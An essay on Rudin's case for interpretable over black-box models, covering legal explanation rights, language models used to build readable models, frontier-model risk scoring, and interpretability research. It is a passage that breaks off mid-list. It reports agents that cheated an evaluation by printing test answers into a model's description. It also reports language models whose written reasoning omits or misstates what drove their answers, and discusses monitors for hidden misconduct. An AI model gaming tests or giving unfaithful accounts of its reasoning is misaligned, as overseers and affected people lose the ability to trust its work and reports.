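### Whether publishing a model invites gaming

Owners also say they keep models secret to stop people from gaming them. Rudin replies that people can game a score only if it was badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness, the only way to improve the score is to become a better borrower, and the lender should welcome that.

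This works for variables that cause the outcome, but many useful variables are only correlated with it, like the number of credit cards in the earlier example. Dropping such a variable would make the lender's predictions worse.

In Danish college admissions, that loss is small. An applicant's ranked list of programmes helps predict whether they will graduate, but Denmark deliberately ignores it when ranking applicants so that they have no reason to misstate their preferences. When Nielsen and colleagues added information such as these lists, their best AUC rose only from 69.6% to 70.5%.

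The risk of gaming gives courts little reason to accept a secret risk score, because a defendant cannot change her age or her past convictions. It is a stronger reason for secrecy in fraud detection, where the people under investigation deliberately change their behaviour and could learn from a published rule what to avoid.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin read the GDPR as requiring an explanation but not an interpretable model, and thought it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

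The EU's highest court has since settled part of this. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as too weak. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the customer must be able to understand which personal data it used and how. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the judgment as also requiring the explanation to be concise and easy to access.

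The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that merely imitates a model's answers, though an authority would still need a way to check. But the court did not require an interpretable model. It suggested that a company could tell the customer how different data would have changed the result, and a lender can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for any black box. The court also held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, so the owner of a readable model has to explain it too, although explaining a four-line rule list takes only a sentence or two.

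The ruling also means that companies can no longer count on trade secrecy to withhold information from customers. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A company that claims one must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and may still decide in the company's favour.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The right applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and college admissions. It also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, which the GDPR may not cover. Article 86 does not require an interpretable model either.

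Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, counts only one standard published so far. The postponement does not mention Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that dates the amendment does not address stay the same. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its model.

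The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the main rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private lender therefore has a reason to install a black box before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

For new systems, the Act may still encourage organisations to choose interpretable models, because these make compliance cheaper. Nielsen and colleagues believe that a logistic regression for college admissions could meet the Act's requirements, but they are unsure whether a transformer could, since nobody can reliably say what drives its decisions.

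### American credit refusals

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to be able to explain why they refused someone credit. As INSEAD Knowledge describes the Act, lenders may still choose any kind of model. A lender can run SHAP on its boosted trees and send the applicant the largest contributions as reasons. INSEAD Knowledge's conclusion that interpretable models are "the only option" wherever the law requires explanations therefore doesn't follow. INSEAD Knowledge itself suggests explaining an opaque model approximately with a simpler one.

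A lender that uses a point score can read the reasons for a decision directly from the points an applicant lost. With a black box, it has to trust a separate method to find them, and different methods often give different reasons. The duty to give reasons favours interpretable models only if someone checks whether the reasons are true.

### Rudin's two mandates

Rudin proposes two possible mandates that go further than any of these laws. The stronger one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such cases could count as false advertising. The weaker one would allow black boxes but require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that buyers could judge whether any extra accuracy justifies using a black box.

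Under both mandates, Rudin leaves the search for an interpretable model to the organisation with the black box. A seller would gain from searching poorly. It could fit only a plain logistic regression or a greedy tree and truthfully report a large accuracy gap. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to keep sellers careful, but critics need data to check a seller's claims. Researchers could compare a three-rule list with COMPAS only because journalists had obtained the Broward County records. The weaker mandate would work better if a regulator named the methods to try, such as an EBM, an optimal tree and an optimised point score, and kept test data that the seller had never seen.

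The stronger mandate also needs a definition of "equally well". In the Danish study, the transformer's AUC was 1.1 points higher than logistic regression's, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The lead is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. With a quarter as many students, the standard error would double to about 0.6, and the same lead would no longer be statistically significant. If "equal" meant "no significant difference", an organisation could get a black box banned or allowed by choosing how many cases to test it on.

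A fixed margin avoids that problem, but it should reflect the consequences of errors in each task. Treating models within 2 points of AUC as equal might seem reasonable for loans, but Nielsen and colleagues estimate that the transformer's 1.1-point advantage would mean 136 more graduates and about $31 million a year for Denmark. Denmark might still decide that a ranking students can understand is worth $31 million. For comparison, Nielsen and colleagues estimate that replacing the current rankings with logistic regression would bring in $86 million a year.

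The stronger mandate could also discourage investment. A company might spend years developing a black box, and a university might then publish an equally accurate point score a month after the product goes on sale. Rudin admits that a ban applied too broadly could deter companies from working in areas where machine learning would benefit society. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public. She thinks academics and charitable foundations would want to do such work.

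This has already happened with bail. New Mexico has used a score from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation to predict new crimes by people awaiting trial. It gives 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for a pending charge and 1 for one missed court date in the past two years, so a 21-year-old with all three scores 6 out of 13. Anyone can see that it ignores the current charge, which a judge might not expect. Risk scores need only court records and a few analysts. A foundation is less likely to pay for a large neural network that reads scans, so losing private investment would matter more for that kind of model.

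The weaker mandate is easier to defend. A seller only has to fit a few extra models, no one has to define equality in law, and buyers get a number they rarely have now.

### A right to a glass box

Garrett and Rudin want a stronger rule for criminal justice than for other decisions. They argue that the US Constitution's fair-trial guarantees already support a right to "glass box" AI, their term for interpretable models. Courts would presume that a model must be interpretable, and a government wanting to use a black box would have to show something like a compelling state interest.

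Garrett and Rudin allow for exceptions. National security might justify keeping parts of a model from the public, although independent researchers would still have to vet it and defence lawyers would still need a glass box. A large, proven advantage in performance might justify a black box with explanations. They argue that the government should not pay for black boxes that have not been shown to beat interpretable models. In *Letter to White House*, they go further and say that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency. This is hard to reconcile with their exception for better black boxes.

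Putting the burden on the government makes a rival model easier to find, because a state can require bidders to submit one before it signs a contract, while a defendant can rarely pay experts to build one.

Their court cases are better evidence for disclosure than for simple models. New York City wrote its own program for interpreting DNA mixtures and refused to show defendants the code. After a federal judge ordered its release in 2016, experts found serious flaws and the city stopped using the program. In New Jersey, outside experts found significant errors in a breathalyser's code after the state's supreme court made the manufacturer disclose it. In both cases experts found the errors by reading the code, without having to replace the program with a short rule. New York's refusal also shows that profit is not the only motive for secrecy, since the city was protecting an expensive program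 it had built for its own use.

Facial recognition is harder. Garrett and Rudin found that ten American states had restricted police use of it, but none required a glass box. Garrett and Rudin would require one for most uses in criminal investigations, and they approve of the several dozen local governments that have stopped using the technology in the meantime. INSEAD Knowledge, however, says a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for recognising faces. A network could show which parts of two faces it matched, but a defence lawyer still could not check why it found them similar. A legislature would have to decide whether such a network counts as a glass box. If it does, the right to a glass box guarantees much less than a readable risk score would provide. If it does not, the right amounts to a ban on facial recognition in most investigations.

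## Using language models to build interpretable models

Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in free text, such as discharge notes. A point score needs its inputs in a table, so someone first has to read the notes and fill it in. A language model can now do this. Although it is a black box, it can help build a readable model, just as boosted trees sped up the search for small decision trees. Methods for doing this differ mainly in whether anyone still has to run the language model once the readable model is in use.

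### Yes-no questions about a document

In *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023), an expert writes yes-no questions about a patient's notes. A program splits the notes into passages and asks a language model each question about each passage. It divides the model's probability of answering "yes" by its combined probability of "yes" and "no", and keeps the highest result across passages for each question. A logistic regression takes these results as inputs and fits one weight per question.

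Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient with heart failure will return within 30 days. The questions below resemble ones from a real study, but the weights are invented. Each answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Does the note mention... | Weight | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| frequent hospital admissions? | +0.9 | Yes | +0.9 |
| a history of drug use? | +0.6 | No | 0 |
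| uncontrolled diabetes? | +0.5 | Yes | +0.5 |
| a weakly pumping heart? | +0.4 | Yes | +0.4 |
| a scheduled follow-up appointment? | −0.7 | Yes | −0.7 |

With a starting value of −2.2, the log odds are −1.1 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^1.1), or 25%. Without the appointment, the risk would be 40%. As with the credit cards in the earlier example, the weight does not prove that booking an appointment prevents a return.

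McInerney and colleagues tested the method on American hospital records with Flan-T5, a language model small enough to run inside a hospital. They used 12 questions to predict readmission and death, and 105 questions from a radiologist to classify chest X-ray reports. These are the AUCs:

| Method | Readmission | Death in hospital | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and logistic regression | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
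| Flan-T5 asked for the outcome directly | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression on 100 words | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| Logistic regression on 30,000 words | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |
| BERT, an older language model trained on the task | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.991 |

The questions did better than the direct prediction on two of the three tasks, but worse than a regression on 30,000 words, too many for anyone to read through. The X-ray comparison puts the questions at a slight disadvantage, because the correct labels came from a program that searches the same reports for certain findings.

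Rounding the answers to yes or no lowered the AUC from 0.626 to 0.603 for readmission and from 0.889 to 0.828 for X-ray reports. Part of the loss occurs because rounding discards uncertainty about unclear notes. But some may occur because the unrounded answers leaked extra information about the outcome, as in concept bottleneck models for images.

The radiologist could examine the weights and criticise them. One sign of a collapsed lung counted as evidence against atelectasis, a loss of air in part of the lung, even though a collapsed lung can cause it. The team suspects that radiologists who find a collapsed lung often don't also report the atelectasis. If so, the weight reflects a real pattern in the records that is misleading about the disease, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

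### Searching for better questions

An expert may not think of the best questions. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, search for them in a loop:

1. The language model lists key phrases from each note, and a regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome. The language model turns these into a first set of questions.
2. The program drops one question. Using a random half of the data, it finds the phrases that add most to the remaining questions.
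3. The language model sees these phrases and suggests several replacements, then answers them for every note.
4. The program compares the old question with a replacement on the other half of the data. A replacement that predicts better usually gets in, and a worse one occasionally does, in proportion to how well it predicts.
5. The program repeats this for each question, usually for five rounds.

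Feng and colleagues prove that with enough data the search settles on the best questions even if the language model's suggestions are often poor, as long as some are good. The final prediction averages over the sets of questions the search passed through, so a doctor has to read several short models instead of one.

A hospital's data scientists already had a model that predicted readmission for heart failure patients from laboratory values and other tabular data. On 500 test patients, it had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about the patients' notes, chosen using 1,000 other patients, raised the AUC to 0.64, while a regression on word counts reached 0.52. The 95% confidence interval for the new AUC runs from 0.58 to 0.70, so a larger test is needed to confirm the improvement. Four clinicians rated the questions 2.5 out of 3 for relevance, and no other method's variables scored above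 2.1.

### Whether the opacity has only moved

In the example, the doctor can follow the sum but not how the language model got the five answers from the note. McInerney and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against questions such as "Is the patient at risk of death?" in a model that predicts deaths, because the language model would make the whole prediction and the regression would add nothing to it. They recommend questions that someone can answer by checking the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

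The objection is much weaker when people can check the answers. Anyone with a patient's note can check whether it mentions an appointment, but nobody can check whether 25% was the right risk for that patient. A hospital can have people check a sample of answers before it uses the model, and can show the doctor the answers next to the risk. This is close to London's argument for tested black boxes, except that the black box here does a small task with a known right answer.

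The error rate depends heavily on the question. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested two Claude models on 232 questions from a national heart registry, using the unedited records of 25 patients. Of 4,214 answers, 87% matched those of trained human readers exactly, 2% matched partly and 9% were wrong. The two human readers agreed with each other about 98% of the time. The models were always right about diabetes and high blood pressure, but right only 68% of the time about past heart attacks. Average accuracy was 96% for simple questions about drugs and events, and 62% for questions about when something happened. Although the models were instructed to decline when unsure, they did so only 1% of the time. The study is small, used models that are no longer the strongest, and comes from a company that employs such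 human readers.

Other audits are more favourable. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), a clinician checked the test scores that a small language model had copied from 600 notes and found 11 errors. According to *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (2025), radiologists agreed with a language model that had read the same reports at least as much as they agreed with each other.

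Small error rates add up, as with typing errors on the COMPAS survey. If each of five answers is right 96% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for 82% of patients. At 90% accuracy per answer, that falls to 59%. The regression is fitted to answers with the same error rate, so its weights account for the usual number of mistakes, but this doesn't correct the prediction for a patient whose answer is wrong. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), clinicians who checked facts taken from discharge notes found that omissions were the most common error. In the worked example, overlooking the appointment would raise the patient's predicted risk from 25% to 40%.

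Software can catch some of these mistakes. The appendicitis system in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) compares each extracted value with fixed limits, treats impossible ones as missing, and shows the doctor the rest beside the risk. This would catch a body temperature of 400 degrees but not an overlooked appointment. (The system then calculates the risk with boosted trees, so its last step is a black box too.)

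A hospital could also run several language models and have a person review the cases where they disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this approach for political texts. Recent language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and the models disagreed most on texts that people also disagreed about. Matheson and colleagues doubt that the hard registry questions were ambiguous in this way, since their human readers nearly always agreed. Several models could therefore all get a fact wrong that a careful reader would get right.

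### Dropping the language model after training

The objection applies only if the language model is run on new cases. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) uses it only to fit an interpretable model. The additive version, Aug-GAM, splits each training text into short phrases. A language model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Aug-GAM adds up the lists for each text and fits one set of weights, w, to the sums. The score of a phrase is its list of numbers, weighted by w and summed.

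Suppose the lists have only two numbers and w is (0.8, 0.4). If "not good" becomes (−1.5, 0.5), its score is −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0. If "poor" becomes (−1.4, 0.6), it scores −0.88, whether or not it appeared in the training texts. The program stores these scores in a dictionary and discards the language model. A person can then classify a new review by looking up its phrases and adding their scores.

The same paper's Aug-Tree starts with an ordinary greedy decision tree. For each phrase the tree splits on, such as "not good", a language model generates 100 similar phrases. The program keeps those that do not make the two resulting groups more mixed, and the split then tests whether the text contains any phrase on the list.

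Aug-GAM was more accurate than the older readable methods and less accurate than a language model trained for the task:

| Task | Training texts | Phrase counts | Aug-GAM | BERT, trained on the task | GPT-3, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 2,313 | 85.0% | 92.8% | 98.0% | 39.6% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 8,530 | 75.0% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 82.7% |
| Emotion in tweets | 16,000 | 89.0% | 89.5% | 93.6% | 45.1% |

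Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so the GPT-3 column is weak evidence about current ones. The dictionary also has tens of thousands of entries, too many for a person to read the whole model, though they can follow any one prediction.

A reader of the dictionary does not need to trust BERT, because any prejudice or mistake from the language model appears as a score that a reviewer can delete if they notice it.

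### Trees written from general knowledge

A language model can also write a decision tree without seeing any records, which could help when a disease is rare or a hospital may not share its data. Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, give the model one example tree, the outcome to predict, the names and units of the variables, and a limit of two levels. The model returns a tree as text, and a second prompt turns the tree into a program. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, follow CART's procedure step by step but have the language model estimate the probabilities that CART would calculate from data.

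Knauer and colleagues compared the language models' trees with optimal trees fitted to data, on 15 datasets of at most a few hundred records each. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The language models' trees typically scored 0.15 to 0.22 lower, but they did better on 27% of the datasets. These included two private medical datasets, where GPT-4o's trees scored 0.66 and 0.59, against 0.49 and 0.45 for the optimal trees.

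Results varied widely between language models. On a dataset of votes in the American Congress, one model's tree scored 0.87 and another's 0.11. Someone without any records cannot tell which tree to use, so even this method needs some data for testing.

### Agents that propose, code and test

Methods published in 2026 repeat that testing as they build the model. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) introduces AgentScore, which produces medical checklists with one point per item. A language model receives descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no patient records, and proposes rules. A program rejects any rule that predicts poorly by itself or overlaps too much with an accepted one. A second language model removes rules that make no medical sense, and a third combines the remaining rules into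 a short list. The program tests each list on data from held-back patients and chooses the cut-off score.

One such list, for people with cystic fibrosis, has four items worth one point each, and two points mean high risk. Patients get a point if their lung function has dropped at least 15% from their best in five years, one if it is now 50% or less, another if it is 30% or less, and one for long courses of intravenous antibiotics.

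Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and ordinary decision trees 0.73, so the checklists were nearly as accurate despite their simpler form. A language model alone, without the tests on data, reached only 0.59. AgentScore's lead over the other point scores may come partly from its richer rules, such as those based on changes over time, which the other programs did not construct on their own.

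Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, have a language model write one rule at a time. Their program, CLIPPER, shows it up to 100 training records and asks for a rule in Python code that picks out positive cases. CLIPPER then tests the rule on all the training records and gives it the weight

α = ½ log(p/q),

where p is the weighted share of records that are positive and match the rule, and q is the share that are negative and match it. (A tiny added constant prevents division by zero.) If p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, α is ½ log 4, or 0.69. CLIPPER halves the weight of the positive records that match and doubles that of the negative ones, so the next sample concentrates on cases that the rules so far get wrong. To classify a new case, a person adds the weights of the rules that match it to a fixed starting value and checks whether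 the total is above zero.

On seven tabular datasets, including COMPAS and the FICO loan data, the language model helped most when data was scarce. With 100 training records, CLIPPER's average error was 24.8%, against 26.2% for the same procedure with a conventional search for rules. With 2,000 records, the conventional search had the lower error, 21.3% against CLIPPER's 22.2%. Giving the language model statistics from the full training data narrowed that gap. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER only with other interpretable methods, so the results do not show how far it falls short of boosted trees.

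CLIPPER's lead was larger on text. On five collections of spam and reviews, with 750 training texts, its error was 16.4%, compared with 26.0% for the conventional search using the same kind of rule. It can also write code that finds values in medical notes. This code correctly found 91% of the values that medical calculators needed, such as laboratory results. A hospital could use the code to fill in some columns without a language model, and a reviewer could read which patterns it looks for. Such code would be harder to write for a question like "Is the patient's diabetes uncontrolled?", because doctors can describe uncontrolled diabetes in many ways.

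In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an agent invents new types of model. The agent, Claude Code or Codex, edits a Python file that defines a model, fits the model to 65 tabular datasets and measures its errors. Another language model reads a text description of the fitted model and answers questions about it, such as what it predicts for a given input. The agent records the model's accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly, then changes the file and repeats the process, typically 50 to 200 times. One resulting model ranked almost as high for accuracy as TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, and the language model answered 71% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% for TabPFN.

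Those tests do not establish that a person could read the model. Some agents cheated by printing the answers to the test questions in the model's description, which the researchers discovered with a second set of questions. A more basic problem is that the description can differ from the model. The model that nearly matched TabPFN prints a single slope for each variable but predicts with a more complicated formula. By the definitions used here, that description is a post-hoc explanation, and a faithful description would be longer.

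### Remembered test data

Language models may have seen the datasets that researchers test them on. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found that GPT-4 could reproduce some popular datasets row by row. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made predictions on memorised data, their accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points after the researchers slightly altered the numbers and format. The same changes made no difference on new data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on tabular language models that explicitly addressed the problem. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that the usual tests miss the problem in smaller and open models.

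A small tree cannot store the answers for hundreds of test records, so memorisation can inflate its accuracy less than it can for a language model that predicts directly. But the language model that builds the tree may still choose variables and cut-offs it memorised from published analyses of the same data. Knauer and colleagues found signs that at least one of their language models had partly memorised 62% of their public datasets.

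When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in their tables with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The names therefore helped, but this test doesn't show whether the language model used them to apply useful knowledge, such as the fact that smoking raises the risk of stroke, or to recall the dataset. The model could not have memorized data published after its training. On one such collection of texts, CLIPPER's error was 6.9%, against 8.4% for the conventional search, so at least some of its advantage on text does not come from remembered answers.

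## Whether the argument holds for frontier AI

Rudin's argument is about models that turn a list of facts into a prediction. People use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, for much more, such as writing software, proving theorems and carrying out long tasks on a computer. Recent ones include Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI. Frontier models are black boxes in both senses, because their calculations are too large for anyone to follow and the companies keep the weights secret.

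### Equal accuracy

No small readable model can write software or prove theorems. A rule list picks one of a few fixed answers, so it cannot compose a program thousands of lines long. Rudin does not claim otherwise. In 2025 she wrote that "unimaginably complex neural network models are dominating computer vision and natural language processing". She counts both as problems with little noise, to which her theory does not apply.

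Noise alone doesn't guarantee that a simple model will be good enough. Predicting the next word, the task on which developers first train language models, is noisy because a sentence can continue in many ways, yet huge networks do it far better than simple models. The argument that noise favors simple models also requires some of them to come close to the good complex ones, and for language none seem to. Developers also have trillions of words to train on, which reduces the overfitting that gives simple models their advantage.

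People can often check a frontier model's output without understanding how the model produced it. A programmer can read and test code the model wrote, and software can check a formal proof line by line. A loan officer can't check a predicted risk of 31% like this, so a readable calculation matters more for the loan than for the code.

### Language models as risk scorers

A lender can also paste an applicant's file into a frontier model and ask for the chance of default. A court could do the same with a defendant, or an employer with a job applicant. Using an opaque model is still a choice, because an interpretable model could score the same people. Rudin would expect little benefit from the frontier model, since she wrote that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems.

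Several studies have compared the two approaches. Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *REACT-LLM*, asked 15 language models to predict seven outcomes for intensive-care patients. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) includes a similar test of Llama-3.3-70B on a wider group of hospital patients. AlMarri et al. (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tried three small language models on loan repayment, and Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, tried one on credit-card default. None of these language models had any training on the task, though the last one saw a few examples. The table gives the AUC of the best language model in each test, in the same order:

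| What the model predicts | Language model | Model trained on past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, intensive-care patients | 0.870 | 0.908 (logistic regression) |
| Return within 30 days, intensive-care patients | 0.523 | 0.733 (logistic regression) |
| Return within 30 days, wider group | 0.527 | 0.776 (boosted trees) |
| Loan repayment | 0.67 | 0.73 (boosted trees) |
| Credit-card default | 0.72 | 0.79 (random forest) |

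Only the first two rows include an interpretable model, a regression with 266 variables. A doctor could read its weights but not calculate its predictions by hand. On the credit-card data, the EBM in TabArena reached 0.784, although with different test splits, so an interpretable model seems to rank those borrowers better than the language model too.

An interpretable model still has to predict well. Wang and colleagues also fitted a decision tree with default settings, and its AUC for predicting death was 0.702, lower than that of all but one of the 15 language models.

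Language models do better in some medical tests. Matsumoto, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, gave GPT-5 the records and scans of 175 patients with bleeding in the brain. Its AUC for predicting death or disability at discharge was 0.85. A logistic regression that also used features a neural network had extracted from the scans did equally well, but GPT-5's risk estimates were less well calibrated and tended to be too low. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test in which GPT-4 received 16 facts that established scores use for cardiac arrest patients. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.85, about the same as the scores', so a hospital would gain no accuracy by using GPT-4 instead of a score that a nurse can add up.

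GPT-5 identified 82% of low-risk patients with upper gut bleeding but only 26% of high-risk ones, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*. The average is 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of clinical predictions, disputes the assumption that language models generally do worse than locally trained models. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

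Some of the problem comes from how people ask models for the risk. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), researchers asked language models to state risks as numbers. Each model used only a few values, which left many people tied and lowered the AUC. If 10% of applicants share the highest score, a lender cannot use the scores to pick out the riskiest 2%.

A lender can also give the language model another model's prediction. When Datta and Prahallad put the random forest's probability into the prompt, the language model's AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.78, about what the forest achieves alone. The language model still caught 11.8 percentage points more of the defaulters than the forest. But a lender could also catch more defaulters by lowering the forest's cut-off, though this would also produce more false alarms, so the higher catch rate is a weak reason to add a second black box.

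*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests whether a language model's general knowledge about reoffending adds anything to the recorded facts about defendants in a randomized trial, and finds that it does not. A criminal record usually predicts reoffending but did not in this group, which shows how general knowledge can mislead in a particular place.

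Language models are more useful when they can read information missing from the table. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, a 2025 paper on text messages and reoffending, reports that adding people's messages raised the AUC by 23% in a women's unit and 29% in men's units. The best models reached 0.72. If the largest reported gain, 35%, produced the 0.72, the recorded facts alone had an AUC of only about 0.53. An interpretable model might capture some of this gain if a language model first answered fixed questions about the messages, but the paper's models use long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret.

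### Visa's payment model

The strongest evidence against Rudin's expectation comes from Visa, the payments company. Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *VRLLM*, trained a small language model, with about a billion weights, on billions of past payments written out as text. Its task was to pick out a very rare kind of payment, which Visa does not disclose. The researchers compared models at the same rate of false alarms and measured the share of the rare payments that each one caught:

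| Model | Rare payments caught |
|---|---|
| Language model trained on payments | 38.3% |
| Visa's existing deep-learning model | 37.5% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 8.1% |
| Best tabular foundation model | 6.1% |
| Frontier models without training on payments | 0% |

The last row is a useful check on current frontier models. Dou and colleagues found that newer generations of models were generally better at the task overall but still caught none of the rare payments at this false-alarm rate.

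Dou and colleagues do not include an additive model or a point score in this comparison, so the loss from using a readable model is unknown, though it is probably large given how far behind the boosted trees were. But the inputs also differed. The language model received merchants' names, while the boosted trees received code numbers for more than 50 million merchants. A code number with that many possible values is not the kind of meaningful column Rudin has in mind, and few lenders have billions of records. Her claim may therefore still hold for ordinary loan files, but "tabular" is too broad a description of where it applies.

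### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lender could send this text to an applicant it turned down. Unlike a LIME or SHAP chart, the text can influence the answer, because the model takes everything it has already written as input. But the model can also reach an answer internally and write out different reasoning.

*GLoC-EHR* tested this on a small language model that lists findings from a patient's record before predicting the outcome. In 2,062 cases, the researchers hid the listed findings from one of the model's two memories and ran it again. For comparison, they hid the same number of unlisted findings. Hiding the listed findings changed what the model listed, but affected its predictions no more than hiding the unlisted ones did. The second memory summarised the whole record, so the same information may have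 reached the prediction that way. Even so, a doctor who read the list would wrongly assume that the prediction depended on it.

The list also contained errors. Even after training that rewarded the model for citing real findings, a program that compared the words found no match in the patient's record for 44% of the items. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answers can also reduce accuracy. In the same study, doing so lowered Llama-3.3-70B's AUC for predicting death from 0.827 to 0.678.

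Larger models' explanations can also omit what influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Similarly, an applicant could be refused because of a fact in her file that should not have been considered, and receive an explanation that omits it.

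Models' written reasoning may be becoming less complete. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone watching for misconduct can still use the text, since a written plan to break a rule is good evidence even if most such plans go unwritten. But the text is not enough for an applicant, who has to know that the stated reason for a decision was the real one.

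### Tracing the internal computation

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to work out what it computes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but the trace showed that this explanation was unfaithful to what the model had computed.

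The trace is an approximation, because the researchers produced it by replacing parts of the network with a more readable substitute. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Rudin's logical objection also applies here, since a readable substitute will differ from the original somewhere.

The Jacobian lens, a newer method that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, has a similar limitation. It reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. For each layer, it measures how small changes would carry through the network, then averages these measurements over many positions in many texts to get a single linear formula. Some positions give very noisy measurements that spoil the average. The improved version groups similar internal states, fits a formula to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.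 Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that this version reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but they present the work as preliminary.

Like LIME, the lens approximates a more complicated calculation with a linear formula. Researchers with access to the network can go further than LIME by changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A successful test supports the tested part of the explanation but doesn't show that the explanation is complete.

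### Partial understanding for monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how its models work. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on safety work with nearer-term results, such as detecting unwanted behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change, from reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

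The case for partial understanding is that a monitor only has to raise the alarm much more often before harmful actions than before harmless ones. Developers can measure this on examples where they know what the model did. This is close to London's argument for tested black boxes, except that the monitor is being tested. But a monitor may miss kinds of misconduct that its test examples do not include. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, adds that current methods rarely connect understanding a model to acting on that understanding, and proposes research to let experts in other fields question and correct a model.

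Banks have begun to study such monitors. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, both analysts at Barclays, built one for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to place a trade. It works in four steps:

1. Just before the agent acts, the monitor reads the activity in several of its layers.
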